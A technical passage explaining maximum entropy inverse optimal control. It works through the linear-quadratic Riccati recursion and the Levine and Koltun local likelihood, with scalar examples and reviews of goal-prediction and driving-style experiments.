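Now suppose that V′(x′) = x′ᵀP′x′ plus a constant. This is true at the end, where P′ = Q_f. Substituting the dynamics gives

J(x, u) = uᵀ(R + BᵀP′B)u + 2uᵀBᵀP′Ax + xᵀ(Q + AᵀP′A)x + constant.

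With S = R + BᵀP′B and K = S⁻¹BᵀP′A, one can complete the square in u:

J(x, u) = (u + Kx)ᵀS(u + Kx) + xᵀ(Q + AᵀP′A − KᵀSK)x + constant.

Only the first term depends on u, so the policy is a Gaussian with mean −Kx and covariance ½S⁻¹, that is, ½(R + BᵀP′B)⁻¹. The integral of exp(−(u + Kx)ᵀS(u + Kx)) over u is the same for every x, so it only adds to the constant. V is therefore quadratic again, with

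P = Q + AᵀP′A − KᵀSK,

and the argument repeats one step earlier. This is the Riccati recursion of the ordinary regulator, and −Kx is the control that the ordinary regulator would apply. The maximum entropy model adds a spread around it.

For the seven-joint arm with 14 state variables, a grid with ten bins per variable needed 10¹⁴ numbers per time step. P is a symmetric 14 × 14 matrix, which has 105. (A real arm is not linear, so this requires either linearising its dynamics or choosing other controls.)

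The noise w enters V only through the constant, so it has no effect on the policy. Under the plain trajectory density, the noise does affect the policy, because that density replaces E[V′] with −log E[exp(−V′)], which gives more weight to noise that happens to lower the cost. Take x′ = x + u + w with a noise variance of 0.5, a control cost of u² and a final cost of x′². On the last step, the causal policy corrects half of the remaining error on average, with or without noise, while the policy from the plain density corrects only a third.

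Anyone who implements the recursion from the original papers should check the signs. Ziebart and colleagues write it for rewards, so their matrices are negative where the ones here are positive. They also include R in their formula for the value of a control but omit it from the printed recursion for the value matrix. Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (2015), include R but exponentiate their quadratic terms with a plus sign, even though they call them costs. If those costs are positive, the integral of the exponential diverges.

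### One state, one control

A scalar example is useful for testing code. Let x′ = x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step and a final cost of x², so that A, B, Q, R and Q_f all equal 1.

| Step | P′ | S = 1 + P′ | Gain K = P′/S | Variance 1/(2S) | P = 1 + P′ − P′²/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Second to last | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Third to last | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.615 | 0.192 | 1.615 |

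On the last step, the model corrects half of the error on average, with a variance of 0.25. One step earlier it corrects 60%, because any remaining error will be penalized twice. At still earlier steps, P converges to about 1.618. Code that follows the recursion printed in 2010 will instead return P = 1 at every step.

If all three costs are ten times larger, P and S are ten times larger too. The gains stay at 0.5 and 0.6, while the variances fall to 0.025 and 0.02. The average response thus reveals only the ratio between state cost and control cost, and the spread around it reveals their scale. On the last step one can solve for both. With final weight q and control weight r, the gain is K = q/(q + r) and the variance is v = 1/(2(q + r)), so

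q = K/(2v) and r = (1 − K)/(2v).

A demonstrator who corrects half the error on average has q = r = 1 if the variance of the correction is 0.25, and q = r = 10 if it is 0.025.

Because the model infers the scale of the cost from the spread of the controls, it treats all unexplained variation as indifference to cost. If recording errors add another 0.25 to the apparent variance of the control, both estimated weights are half their true size, unless the model also describes the sensor. The covariance ½S⁻¹ does not depend on the state, so the model predicts the same scatter in a large correction as in a small one, whereas in people motor noise grows with the size of the command.

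### Matching second moments

For longer movements and larger matrices there is no such direct solution, and the fit proceeds by gradient steps. Each step begins with a backward pass, which computes K and S at every time step under the current weights. A forward pass then tracks the mean μ and covariance C of the state:

μ′ = (A − BK)μ

C′ = (A − BK)C(A − BK)ᵀ + ½BS⁻¹Bᵀ + W

With state mean μ and covariance C, the model's second moments are E[xxᵀ] = C + μμᵀ and E[uuᵀ] = K E[xxᵀ] Kᵀ + ½S⁻¹. The gradient is again the expected features minus the demonstrated ones. For R, it is the sum of E[uuᵀ] over time minus the corresponding sum of uuᵀ averaged across the recordings. The gradient for Q has the same form, with xxᵀ summed over the running steps, and the gradient for Q_f uses xxᵀ at the final step only.

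Suppose a two-step movement in the scalar example starts at x = 2. The first control has mean −1.2 and variance 0.2, so the next state has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. The second control has mean −0.4 and variance 0.3. The expected sum of squared controls is therefore (1.44 + 0.2) + (0.16 + 0.3) = 2.1. If the sum averages 1.6 in the demonstrations, the gradient for the control weight is 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5, and the weight should increase.

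Expected cost provides another test in the same example. The lowest possible cost from x = 2 is 1.6 × 2² = 6.4, and the model's expected cost is 7.4. Without process noise, this gap is always half a unit per control value, whatever the weights, so it is 1 for the two control values here. The best overall scale therefore has a closed form once the ratios between the weights are fixed. If the demonstrations exceed the minimum cost by only 0.2 on average under the weights above, the likelihood peaks when all the weights are five times larger, which raises the average excess to 1.

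Because the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's moments, it has the same expected cost as the demonstrator under every quadratic cost, even if the demonstrator is not Gaussian. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss (the average negative log-probability of the controls that occur) among all predictors given only these moments and the dynamics.

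### Convexity and positive definite matrices

With deterministic dynamics, the negative log-likelihood is jointly convex in Q, R and Q_f because Z is exact. With random dynamics, convexity is instead guaranteed for the average demonstrated cost minus V(x₁), whose gradient is the difference in moments given above. This function equals the negative log-likelihood if the noise in the recordings averages out as expected under the model, but the two can differ when there are only a few recordings. Convexity doesn't make the solution unique, since different cost matrices can produce the same policy.

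The model exists only if S = R + BᵀP′B is positive definite at every time step. Otherwise some direction in control space has zero or negative cost, and the integral over u is infinite. S is always positive definite if R is positive definite and Q and Q_f are positive semidefinite, meaning that no state has negative cost.

These conditions are stricter than necessary, but relaxing them makes the policy's existence depend on the length of the movement. If the control weight in the scalar example is changed to −0.5, the last step has S = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is still positive, and the policy has a gain of 2 and a variance of 1. It overshoots the target because the negative weight rewards large controls. The recursion then gives P = 1 + 1 − 1/0.5 = 0, so S = −0.5 one step earlier, and the policy doesn't exist for movements longer than one step.

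A gradient step can cross this boundary. A simple safeguard is to attempt a Cholesky factorisation of every S, which fails unless the matrix is positive definite, and to shorten the step if any factorisation fails. Another is to write R = LLᵀ and optimise over L, which keeps R positive semidefinite, but the problem may no longer be convex.

### Tasks without a fixed end

A reach ends when the hand arrives, whereas hovering or balancing can go on indefinitely. In these cases one usually discounts future costs by a factor γ per step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, give the solution for a model with a temperature α, which sets how much the entropy counts relative to the cost. The policy no longer depends on time. It is a Gaussian with mean −Kx and covariance (α/2)(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹, where

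K = γ(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

P = Q + KᵀRK + γ(A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK).

These formulas come from the paper's lemma and its proof. An earlier theorem in the paper states the same result, but with misprints in both equations. A solution exists only if some linear controller can stabilize the discounted system.

In the scalar example with α = 1 and almost no discounting, the gain is 0.618 and the variance is 0.191, which are the limits of the values in the table. With γ = 0.9 they are 0.588 and 0.206, so a demonstrator who cares less about the future makes slightly weaker corrections, with slightly more variable actions. In inverse optimal control, α is redundant because doubling it has the same effect on the policy as halving every cost. We can therefore fix α at 1 and let the cost weights set the scale.

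Zhang and colleagues used the closed form to test a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policies can take nearly any shape. On a system with five states and five controls, they trained it at four temperatures between 0.1 and 5, and the means and covariances of its controls came close to the exact ones. The linear-quadratic case can also test inverse methods, because an approximation that can't recover known weights here is unlikely to do so on a harder problem.

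### Learning to hover from noisy demonstrations

In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues used a linearised, noisy helicopter simulator to test what happens when the demonstrator is inconsistent. The demonstrator was the optimal controller for hovering under a known quadratic cost, with noise added to its controls. They recorded five trajectories of 100 time steps each, learned a cost from them, computed the optimal controller for that cost, and measured how that controller performed under the true cost.

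The comparison method was maximum margin planning, which selects a cost function under which the demonstration has a lower cost than every alternative by a margin. It performed poorly because no cost function meets this requirement: no trajectory that is optimal for any cost function has the same features as these noisy demonstrations. The controller derived from the maximum entropy cost function performed better than the demonstrations.

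The fitted policy has the same second moments as the demonstrations, and its optimal controller is the same policy without the scatter. Removing the scatter shrinks the second moments of both states and controls, which lowers any quadratic cost with positive semidefinite matrices. The controller therefore improves on the demonstrations even when the true cost is an unknown cost of this form. In the scalar example, the sum of squared controls drops from 2.1 to 1.6, and the sum of squared states after the start drops from 1.3 to 0.8.

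However, the guarantee requires the true cost to be quadratic in the modelled variables. The simulated demonstrator met this condition because it was a linear-quadratic controller with added noise. The study is good evidence that the method tolerates noise, but it doesn't test what happens when a pilot cares about something a quadratic cost can't express.

### Predicting where a movement is going

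The same model can infer a goal from the start of a movement. Fit one cost for each kind of movement, run the recursion for each candidate goal g, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(g | movement so far) ∝ P(g) · Π π(uₜ | xₜ, g).

Suppose a cursor is at 0, with one time step remaining and two equally likely buttons at +2 and −2. If the control and final weights both equal 1, the predicted movement has a mean of +1 for the first button and −1 for the second, with a variance of 0.25 in each case. After a movement u, the odds in favour of the first button are exp(8u) to 1. A movement of 0.1 gives odds of about 2 to 1, and one of 0.6 gives about 120 to 1. The scale of the cost determines how confident these predictions are. If the fitted weights were ten times larger, the movement of 0.1 would give odds of about 3,000 to 1.

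Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012), in *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, applied this idea to predicting which target a computer user is moving the cursor towards. Some interfaces use such predictions to make pointing easier by modifying the likely target. Simple prediction methods often fail when many targets lie close together. Treating past pointing movements as approximate solutions to a control problem gave more accurate predictions. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) reports that stochastic optimal control models explain average pointing behaviour significantly better than jerk minimisation or a simple model of the movement dynamics.

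Monfort and colleagues extended the cursor method to hands moving in three dimensions. They used CAD-120, a Cornell dataset of 120 depth-camera videos of people doing things like making cereal, taking medicine or stacking objects. The ten-number state consists of the hand's position, velocity and acceleration along each axis, plus a constant. The control is the hand's velocity. This choice makes the dynamics exactly linear, but the model can't represent joint torques, and its entropy is over hand velocities.

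They fitted two cost matrices for each type of movement. One applies throughout the movement and contains only velocity and acceleration terms, so that the model learns how people move rather than where the objects were. The other penalises the distance between the final position and the goal. An L1 penalty reduces overfitting for movement types with few examples. The recursion requires the movement's duration, so they estimated the remaining time from the distance to the candidate goal and the average speed for that type of movement. The prior over goals gave more weight to nearby objects and to activities that often follow the previous two.

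The original labels divide the videos into ten sub-activities, such as reaching, pouring and placing. Monfort and colleagues reduced these to nine classes. They merged "moving" with the activity that followed, because its goal depends on that activity. They also dropped the label for movements without a goal and split "opening" into opening a jar and opening a microwave. They held out a tenth of the data, 63 movements, for testing.

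In *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, Gaurav and Ziebart (2019) later changed the training objective and tested the new version on the same dataset. The table shows the accuracy of both versions in percent. "Boundaries known" means the model was given the start and end of each sub-activity.

| Share of movement observed | Monfort and colleagues, boundaries known | Monfort and colleagues, boundaries unknown | Gaurav and Ziebart, boundaries known |
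|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.9 | 66.7 | 81.8 |
| 40% | 82.5 | 69.8 | 86.4 |
| 60% | 84.1 | 76.1 | 90.1 |
| 80% | 90.4 | 77.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first row matters most for a robot that needs to yield or help early. After a fifth of the movement, the 2015 model identified the activity 80.9% of the time with known boundaries (about 51 of the 63 test movements). A robot in a kitchen has to find the boundaries itself, so the 66.7% is a closer estimate of the accuracy it could achieve. With so few test movements, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way. The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence of predictive ability, because the hand has already arrived by then.

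The previous best method on this dataset, by Hema Koppula and Ashutosh Saxena, reached 86.0% after the whole movement with known boundaries and 68.2% without them. The comparison isn't fair because those figures are for the unmodified dataset, which has different classes and includes the movements without a goal that Monfort and colleagues removed. They acknowledge the difference and argue that merging "moving" into other activities made early prediction harder, since the first halves of many movements now look alike. That may be true, but nobody ran both methods on the same labels.

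The linear-quadratic model processed all 63 test movements in 1.05 seconds on a 2012 laptop processor, and training all nine models took less than an hour.

### Training for the goal instead of the trajectory

The 2015 model is trained to maximise the probability of the recorded trajectory given its goal, but people use it to find the probability of the goal given part of a trajectory. With the right model and unlimited data, applying Bayes' rule to the trained model gives correct goal probabilities. Gaurav and Ziebart argue that with limited data, errors in the trajectory model can produce poor goal probabilities, so they maximise the probability of the true goal directly.

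For a partial movement and a candidate goal g, define

D(g) = E[f(whole movement) | g] − f(part observed) − E[f(remainder) | g],

where the second expectation starts from the current state. This is the gradient of the log-probability of the partial movement given g. The gradient of the log-probability of the true goal g* is then

D(g*) − Σ P(g | movement so far) D(g), summed over all candidate goals.

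The second term subtracts what the candidates have in common. If a change in the weights makes the observed movement more probable by the same factor under every goal, it improves the objective for trajectory training but has no effect on the one for goal training. In the example with two buttons, goal training would adjust the scale until odds like 2 to 1 matched how often people ended up at each button.

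This objective is not concave, so the optimiser may stop at a local maximum. Gaurav and Ziebart start from the weights that maximise the trajectory likelihood. This ensures that the final weights predict goals on the training data at least as well as the initial ones. Starting from zeros or random values led to very similar weights.

The method was tested on recordings of people steering the arm of a Baxter robot towards one of several hanging balls by moving their own arm in front of a camera. Eighteen people produced 1,080 movements. After 60% of the movement, goal training identified the right ball 92.8% of the time, compared with 64.3% for trajectory training and 58.6% for choosing the nearest ball. After 20% of the movement the two training methods were tied at 28.6%, and after 80% all three methods were always right, so goal training helped mainly in the middle of the movement. These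 results may come from a small test set, since nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of one fourteenth (92.8% is 13 out of 14), which would be surprising if the test had used all 1,080 movements.

On CAD-120 the improvement is smaller, from 84.1% to 90.1% at the same point. Macro recall, which averages the detection rate over activities so that rare and common ones count equally, fell from 94.2% to 87.5%. Goal training apparently did better on common activities and worse on rare ones. The older objective could be better for a robot that must never miss a particular rare movement.

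### Where a quadratic cost breaks down

Gaurav and Ziebart assume that there are no obstacles, which a quadratic cost can't easily represent. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle one unit to the left and half pass it one unit to the right. Measured from the obstacle, the average position is 0 and the average squared position is 1. A Gaussian can match both averages exactly, but its most probable path goes straight through the obstacle. More data won't help, because the Gaussian already matches the averages it was fitted to.

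Other costs from the previous section don't fit the linear-quadratic setting either. A quadratic cost can pull a joint towards the middle of its range, but it can't let the joint move without penalty until it reaches a limit. A Gaussian policy also gives some probability to torques that no muscle can produce.

Levine and Koltun note that linear-quadratic methods are much harder to use in inverse optimal control than in the forward problem. In the forward problem, the cost is known, and a solver can repeatedly approximate it around the current best trajectory. A similar approach to the inverse problem is to fit quadratic matrices that vary over time, so that they describe the cost near one particular path.

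If someone reaches around a mug to the left of the direct path, the fitted matrices will contain a push to the right halfway through the movement. If the mug is on the right the next day, the same matrices will still push to the right, into the mug, because they describe where the cost rose and fell along one path and have no term for the mug's position. A weight on a feature that measures proximity to the mug would still apply after the mug moved.

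*Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control* (Monfort, 2017) describes a related problem that arises even if the cost carries over. A cost learned around one path needs a reference path in the new scene, and a poorly chosen one can produce motions that no person would accept. *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (Byravan, Monfort and colleagues) makes the same objection to local methods in general.

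Monfort's remedy is to add waypoints to the linear-quadratic model. A discrete planner first finds a coarse route through a graph of 210,000 arm configurations, using learned preferences about obstacles. Each waypoint w on that route adds a penalty (x − w)ᵀM_w(x − w) at its time step, where M_w is a learned matrix shared by all waypoints. The total cost is still quadratic, so the recursion works as before, with M_w added to P at each waypoint's time step.

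Monfort tested this on a seven-joint robot arm with three tasks: approaching an object from the right, approaching it from the left, and carrying a full can without spilling. Four people gave 16 demonstrations each per task. In scenes not used for training, the arm avoided all obstacles and met the task's requirements 90%, 88% and 66% of the time, respectively. On the can task, the planner alone succeeded 45% of the time, so the continuous model helped considerably. Monfort attributes the remaining failures mainly to the graph, which was too coarse to represent the small changes in tilt that keep a can from spilling.

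## Approximating the likelihood around each demonstration

Levine and Koltun learn weights on general features and use a quadratic only to approximate the integral around each demonstration. They update the quadratic for each trial setting of the weights. Fitting the weights does not require a grid or computing an optimal trajectory.

### Deriving the local likelihood

Stack all the controls of a demonstration into one vector u with d entries. For a planar two-joint arm recorded at 200 time steps, d is 400. Since the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the cost of the trajectory is a function c(u) of the controls alone. With g and H as its gradient and Hessian at the demonstration, a small change δ in the controls gives

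c(u + δ) ≈ c(u) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

The partition function is the integral of exp(−c) over all δ. To compute it, complete the square:

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ = ½(δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

Only the first term on the right depends on δ, and it belongs to a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. Its integral is (2π)^(d/2) |H|^(−1/2), so

Z ≈ exp(−c(u)) · exp(½gᵀH⁻¹g) · (2π)^(d/2) |H|^(−1/2).

Dividing exp(−c(u)) by Z cancels c(u). The logarithm of what is left is the local likelihood:

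log p(u) ≈ −½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The log-likelihood of several demonstrations is the sum of their individual log-likelihoods. Levine and Koltun use reward rather than cost, so their H has the opposite sign from the one here, and their formula contains +½gᵀH⁻¹g and log|−H|.

The term −½gᵀH⁻¹g penalises a slope at the demonstration. The quadratic has its minimum at u − H⁻¹g, where the cost is ½gᵀH⁻¹g lower than at the demonstration. The term ½ log|H| favours high curvature, which concentrates the density near the minimum. The two terms balance each other, since higher curvature also increases the cost of any deviation from the minimum.

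The two-step scalar movement from the previous section provides a check. It starts at x = 2, all its weights equal 1, and its optimal controls are −1.2 and −0.4. Suppose the demonstrated controls are −1 and −0.5. Then g = (1, 0), and H has 6 and 4 on the diagonal and 2 off it, so |H| = 20 and gᵀH⁻¹g = 0.2. The excess cost should be half of this, 0.1, which matches the difference between the demonstration's cost of 6.5 and the optimal cost of 6.4. The log-likelihood is −0.1 + 1.50 − 1.84 = −0.44, which is exact because the problem is linear-quadratic.

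If the cost is linear in the features, the derivative with respect to weight θₖ is

∂L/∂θₖ = −gₖᵀh + ½hᵀHₖh + ½tr(H⁻¹Hₖ), with h = H⁻¹g,

where gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and Hessian of feature k. This is again the expected feature minus the demonstrated one, with the expectation taken over the local Gaussian. The first two terms give the change in the feature from the demonstration to the bottom of the valley, and the trace gives the contribution of the Gaussian's spread. In the example, the sum of squared controls is 1.25 in the demonstration and 1.6 at the bottom, and the spread adds 0.5. The derivative is therefore 2.1 − 1.25 = 0.85, and the control weight should increase.

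For a linear cost, the local likelihood is also concave in the weights θ wherever H is positive definite, because g and H are linear in θ, gᵀH⁻¹g is jointly convex in g and H, and log|H| is concave in H. The approximation therefore preserves the concavity of the exact likelihood for linear costs, but not when the cost is represented by a Gaussian process.

### Expanding at the demonstration

The standard Laplace approximation finds the mode of the density and expands there, where the slope is zero. Finding the mode means solving an optimal control problem every time the weights change. Levine and Koltun instead expand at the demonstration and keep the slope term, which corrects for the demonstration's distance from the local mode.

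Both versions are exact on a linear-quadratic problem. On other problems, expanding at the demonstration can bias the weights. One example is a single control u with cost θu⁴, which is flat near zero and steep farther out. At a demonstrated u, the gradient is 4θu³ and the second derivative is 12θu², so the slope term is −⅔θu⁴. If the average of u⁴ over the demonstrations is m, the local fit gives θ = 3/(4m), while the exact likelihood gives θ = 1/(4m). The fitted weight is three times too large, and more data will not correct it. The textbook version can't be used here because the second derivative at the mode is zero.

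The exact Z depends only on the starting state and the weights, so all demonstrations from the same start share it. Because the local method expands around each demonstration, it produces a separate estimate of Z for each one. As a result, the approximate density need not integrate to one, and in the quartic example it integrates to 1.5.

### The scale of the weights

Multiplying the cost by α multiplies g, H and gᵀH⁻¹g by α, and it adds d log α to log|H|. As a function of α, the log-likelihood is therefore

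−½α gᵀH⁻¹g + (d/2) log α + constant,

which has its maximum at

α = d / (gᵀH⁻¹g).

With several demonstrations of equal length, the denominator is the average of gᵀH⁻¹g. At the best scale, the average excess cost is d/2, or half a unit per control value, as in the linear-quadratic model.

In the two-step example, α = 2/0.2 = 10. If the demonstrated controls were ten times closer to the optimum, at −1.18 and −0.41, the excess cost would be a hundred times smaller and α would be 1,000. For a perfectly optimal demonstration, gᵀH⁻¹g is zero. The likelihood then has no maximum, because a larger α, which corresponds to a more consistent demonstrator, always increases it.

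Simulated demonstrations often cause this problem because an optimiser produced them. Levine and Koltun would not detect a wrong scale in their tests on simulated tasks, because they score a learned cost by its optimal paths, which do not depend on the scale.

Smooth recordings of people cause a milder form of this problem. Under the model, every control value deviates independently, but filtered motion capture data contain far fewer independent deviations than samples. Resampling a smooth reach from 100 to 200 time steps doubles d but hardly changes the excess cost if the features include the factor Δt, so α doubles too. Fitted scales are therefore not comparable between recordings with different sampling rates.

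An L2 penalty (β/2) Σθₖ² keeps the scale finite. For a perfectly optimal demonstration and weights θ = αθ₀, where θ₀ has length 1, the best scale becomes √(d/(2β)), which is 100 when d = 200 and β = 0.01. The penalty alone sets this number, so it doesn't measure how consistent the demonstrator is. If only the ratios between the weights matter, one can instead fix the overall scale. It should be fairly large, because at a small scale the curvature term can outweigh the slope term and shift weight towards steep features.

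### Computing the derivatives

A torque early in a reach affects every later state, so g and H must account for the dynamics. Let Aₜ and Bₜ be the derivatives of state xₜ with respect to the previous state and the current control, and let cₓ and cᵤ be the derivatives of one step's cost with respect to its state and control. A single backward pass gives the gradient:

ρₜ = cₓ + Aₜ₊₁ᵀρₜ₊₁

gₜ = cᵤ + Bₜᵀρₜ

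Here ρₜ is the derivative of the total remaining cost with respect to xₜ, and at the last step it equals cₓ. For neural networks, this procedure is called backpropagation through time.

The paper has two indexing errors that matter for implementation. The first is in the equation that relates states to controls, for which the Levine and Koltun project page has an erratum. The derivative of xₜ with respect to an earlier control uₛ should be AₜAₜ₋₁⋯Aₛ₊₁Bₛ, and it is zero for later controls. The second is in the gradient recursion, which runs backwards in time but stores its intermediate result at t + 1 instead of t − 1.

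The Hessian has three parts:

H = cᵤᵤ + Xᵀcₓₓ X + Σ cₓ · ∂²x/∂u², with X = ∂x/∂u.

Here cᵤᵤ and cₓₓ are the second derivatives of the cost with respect to all controls and all states. The sum runs over every state variable at every time step and contains the curvature of the dynamics. A feature that multiplies states by controls, such as mechanical power, also requires mixed derivatives, which the paper's formula leaves out.

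One can build the whole of H and factorise it. The work grows with the cube of d, and so with the cube of both the path length and the number of controls per step. For a seven-joint arm with 200 time steps, d = 1,400, and factorising H takes about 0.9 billion multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. A recording ten times longer takes a thousand times as much work. Each time the weights change, every demonstration also needs a new factorisation. Levine and Koltun consider this direct approach quite feasible for paths of moderate length.

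For longer paths, the method drops the sum containing the dynamics' second derivatives, which amounts to linearising the dynamics around the demonstration. The amount of computation then grows only linearly with the path length.

This simplification can fail even when the demonstration is optimal. Suppose a car travels one unit in direction u, so its sideways position is sin u, and the cost is (sin u − 2)². The car can't reach 2, so the best heading is 90 degrees, where the gradient is zero. The true second derivative there is 2, but omitting the curvature of the dynamics makes it 0, so the local Gaussian has no finite width. The dropped sum depends on the slope of the cost with respect to the states, which can be nonzero at an optimum because only the gradient with respect to the actions has to be zero.

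If each step's cost is convex in state and control, the linearised H has no negative eigenvalues. In Levine and Koltun's tests, the direct and linearised versions gave similar results.

### The equivalent linear-quadratic recursion

Levine and Koltun describe two linear-time algorithms. One solves Hh = g with a pass in each direction through the time steps. The other treats the expansion as a linear-quadratic problem, which they think may be easier to implement. It is the recursion from the previous section, with linear terms added because the demonstration need not lie at the bottom of the valley. Primes mark the next time step, and N′ and n′ are zero at the end:

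M = cₓₓ + N′ and m = cₓ + n′

S = cᵤᵤ + BᵀMB and s = cᵤ + Bᵀm

N = AᵀMA − AᵀMB S⁻¹BᵀMA

n = Aᵀm − AᵀMB S⁻¹s

Here cₓₓ and cᵤᵤ refer to one time step. S and s are the curvature and slope of the remaining cost with respect to the current control, assuming that all later controls respond optimally. The quantities in the likelihood are sums over time:

gᵀH⁻¹g = Σ sᵀS⁻¹s and log|H| = Σ log|S|.

For the two-step example, A and B equal 1 and every second derivative is 2. The recursion gives the following values.

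| Step | M | m | S | s | N | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | not needed | not needed |

The sum of s²/S is 0.2 and the product of the S values is 20, as before. These S values are twice those in the previous section because the second derivative of u² is 2. The entire deviation came from the first control. The last control has s = 0 because −0.5 was the best response to the state the demonstrator had reached.

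For the seven-joint arm, each step involves matrices of at most 14 × 14, so 200 steps take a few million operations instead of 0.9 billion. Levine and Koltun maximise the likelihood with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses only gradients.

### When the Hessian is not positive definite

The Gaussian integral is finite only if H is positive definite, meaning that the cost curves upwards in every direction around the demonstration. If the cost curves downwards in some direction, the demonstration lies on a ridge or saddle of the trial cost, and the local likelihood does not exist.

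Checking that the determinant is positive is not enough. A Hessian with eigenvalues −1, −1 and 4 describes a saddle, but its determinant is 4, so taking the logarithm raises no error. The slope term then has the wrong sign in the two directions with negative eigenvalues. A slope of size k in either direction adds ½k² to the computed log-likelihood, so the optimiser would move towards weights under which the demonstration is far from optimal. Applying the Cholesky test from the previous section to H, or to every S in the recursion, detects the problem.

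Random starting weights may give an H that is not positive definite. Levine and Koltun therefore add a dummy feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian is the identity matrix. Its weight θᵣ changes H to H + θᵣI, which raises every eigenvalue by θᵣ. They double θᵣ until H is positive definite for all demonstrations and then start the fit.

The dummy feature does not describe anything the demonstrator cares about, so its weight must end at zero. Lowering it too fast makes H nearly singular and the computation unstable. Levine and Koltun use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds

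−½μθᵣ² + λθᵣ

to the log-likelihood and solves a series of optimisation problems. After each one, it replaces λ with λ − μθᵣ, and it multiplies μ by ten if θᵣ has not decreased.

To see why λ helps, suppose the log-likelihood rises by 5 for each unit of θᵣ. With μ = 10 and λ = 0, the best θᵣ is 0.5. The update then sets λ to −5, which cancels the rise exactly, and the next optimisation returns θᵣ = 0. With the quadratic penalty alone, μ would have to be 50,000 to bring θᵣ down to 0.0001.

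If the features include the squared controls, a large enough weight on them also gives a valid starting point. From there, a linear cost does not need the dummy feature, as long as the optimiser shortens any step that fails the Cholesky test. The log-likelihood falls to minus infinity at the edge of the valid region, so maximising it pushes the weights away from that edge.

Sometimes the true cost itself lies outside the valid region. Suppose a hand passes a hot plate at a sideways distance u from its centre, with cost

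θ₁u² + θ₂ exp(−u²/2).

The first feature favours the direct path over the centre, and the second favours avoiding the heat. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2.27, the cost is lowest at u = ±0.5. It is only 0.017 higher at the centre, so a noisy demonstrator will often pass over it. The second derivative of the cost at the centre is 2θ₁ − θ₂ = −0.27.

A single demonstration at u = 0 therefore rules out the true weights. The fit has to keep θ₂ below 2θ₁, and every cost that meets this condition has its only minimum at u = 0. The fitted cost then describes a person who heads straight for the centre, even though the real person avoids it on either side. If θᵣ does not go to zero, or the fit ends very close to the edge of the valid region, it is worth checking whether one or two demonstrations are the cause.

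### Arms with two to eight links

Levine and Koltun tested how the method scales on simulated planar arms with two to eight links. Each link adds a torque to the action and an angle and a velocity to the state, so the state grows from 4 to 16 dimensions. They used the same true cost as in their comparison of linear and nonlinear costs.

Processing time increased moderately with the number of links, and the learned costs did not get noticeably worse. The grid-based maximum entropy method was already intractable with three links. A third method, by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov, learns a value function instead of a cost. Its processing time grew exponentially because it divided the torques into bins.

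This difference is expected given the algorithms. Going from two links to eight enlarges the matrices in the recursion from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16, so each multiplication takes 64 times as much computation. A grid with ten bins per dimension would have 10¹² times as many cells.

The test shows that the method can handle high-dimensional motion, but the linear version learned the same 26 weights (for the grid of Gaussians and the squared torque) however many links the arm had. These features could also represent the true cost. A person's arm might need separate weights for each joint, and the number of weights would then grow with the number of joints.

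### Three driving styles

Levine and Koltun tested the method on human demonstrations in a driving simulator with continuous gas, brake and steering controls. They fitted the Gaussian process version of the cost to sixteen 13-second examples of driving in three styles. The aggressive driver cut off other cars, the evasive driver drove fast but kept clear of them, and the tailgater followed closely behind. The features were speed, distance from the lane centres, and Gaussians around the front, back and sides of the other cars.

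Nobody knows a human driver's true cost function, so the evaluation compared driving statistics for paths generated from the learned cost function with those for human demonstrations. The demonstrations started from the same states and were not part of the training data. "Time behind" and "time in front" count the seconds spent within two car lengths of another car. Some of these times exceed 13 seconds, so they must be totals over several paths.

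| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time behind (s) | Time in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The learned costs clearly separate the three styles. Levine and Koltun describe the learned drivers' statistics as similar to the human ones, which is fair for the aggressive driver but less so for the tailgater. The learned tailgater drove 15% slower than the human and spent no time just in front of another car, while the human spent 7 seconds there. The human may have overtaken one car to follow the next, whereas the learned driver stayed behind one car. The learned evasive driver also spent 60% more time close behind other cars than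 the human did.

Paths optimised for a cost will naturally differ somewhat from a person's noisier driving. There are no error bars, so it is hard to say which of the smaller differences are real. But a difference of 18 km/h is large enough to matter when predicting where a tailgater will be in a few seconds.

### Results on recorded traffic

The local likelihood has done worse on data from real roads. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used it as a baseline for predicting the paths of cars in two datasets. One contained 44,000 four-second trajectories of an autonomous vehicle on a Massachusetts highway. The other, NGSIM, contained 96,512 five-second trajectories from dense traffic on US-101. The cost was linear in ten features, including distance to the goal, distance from the lane centre, acceleration and distance to the nearest obstacle.

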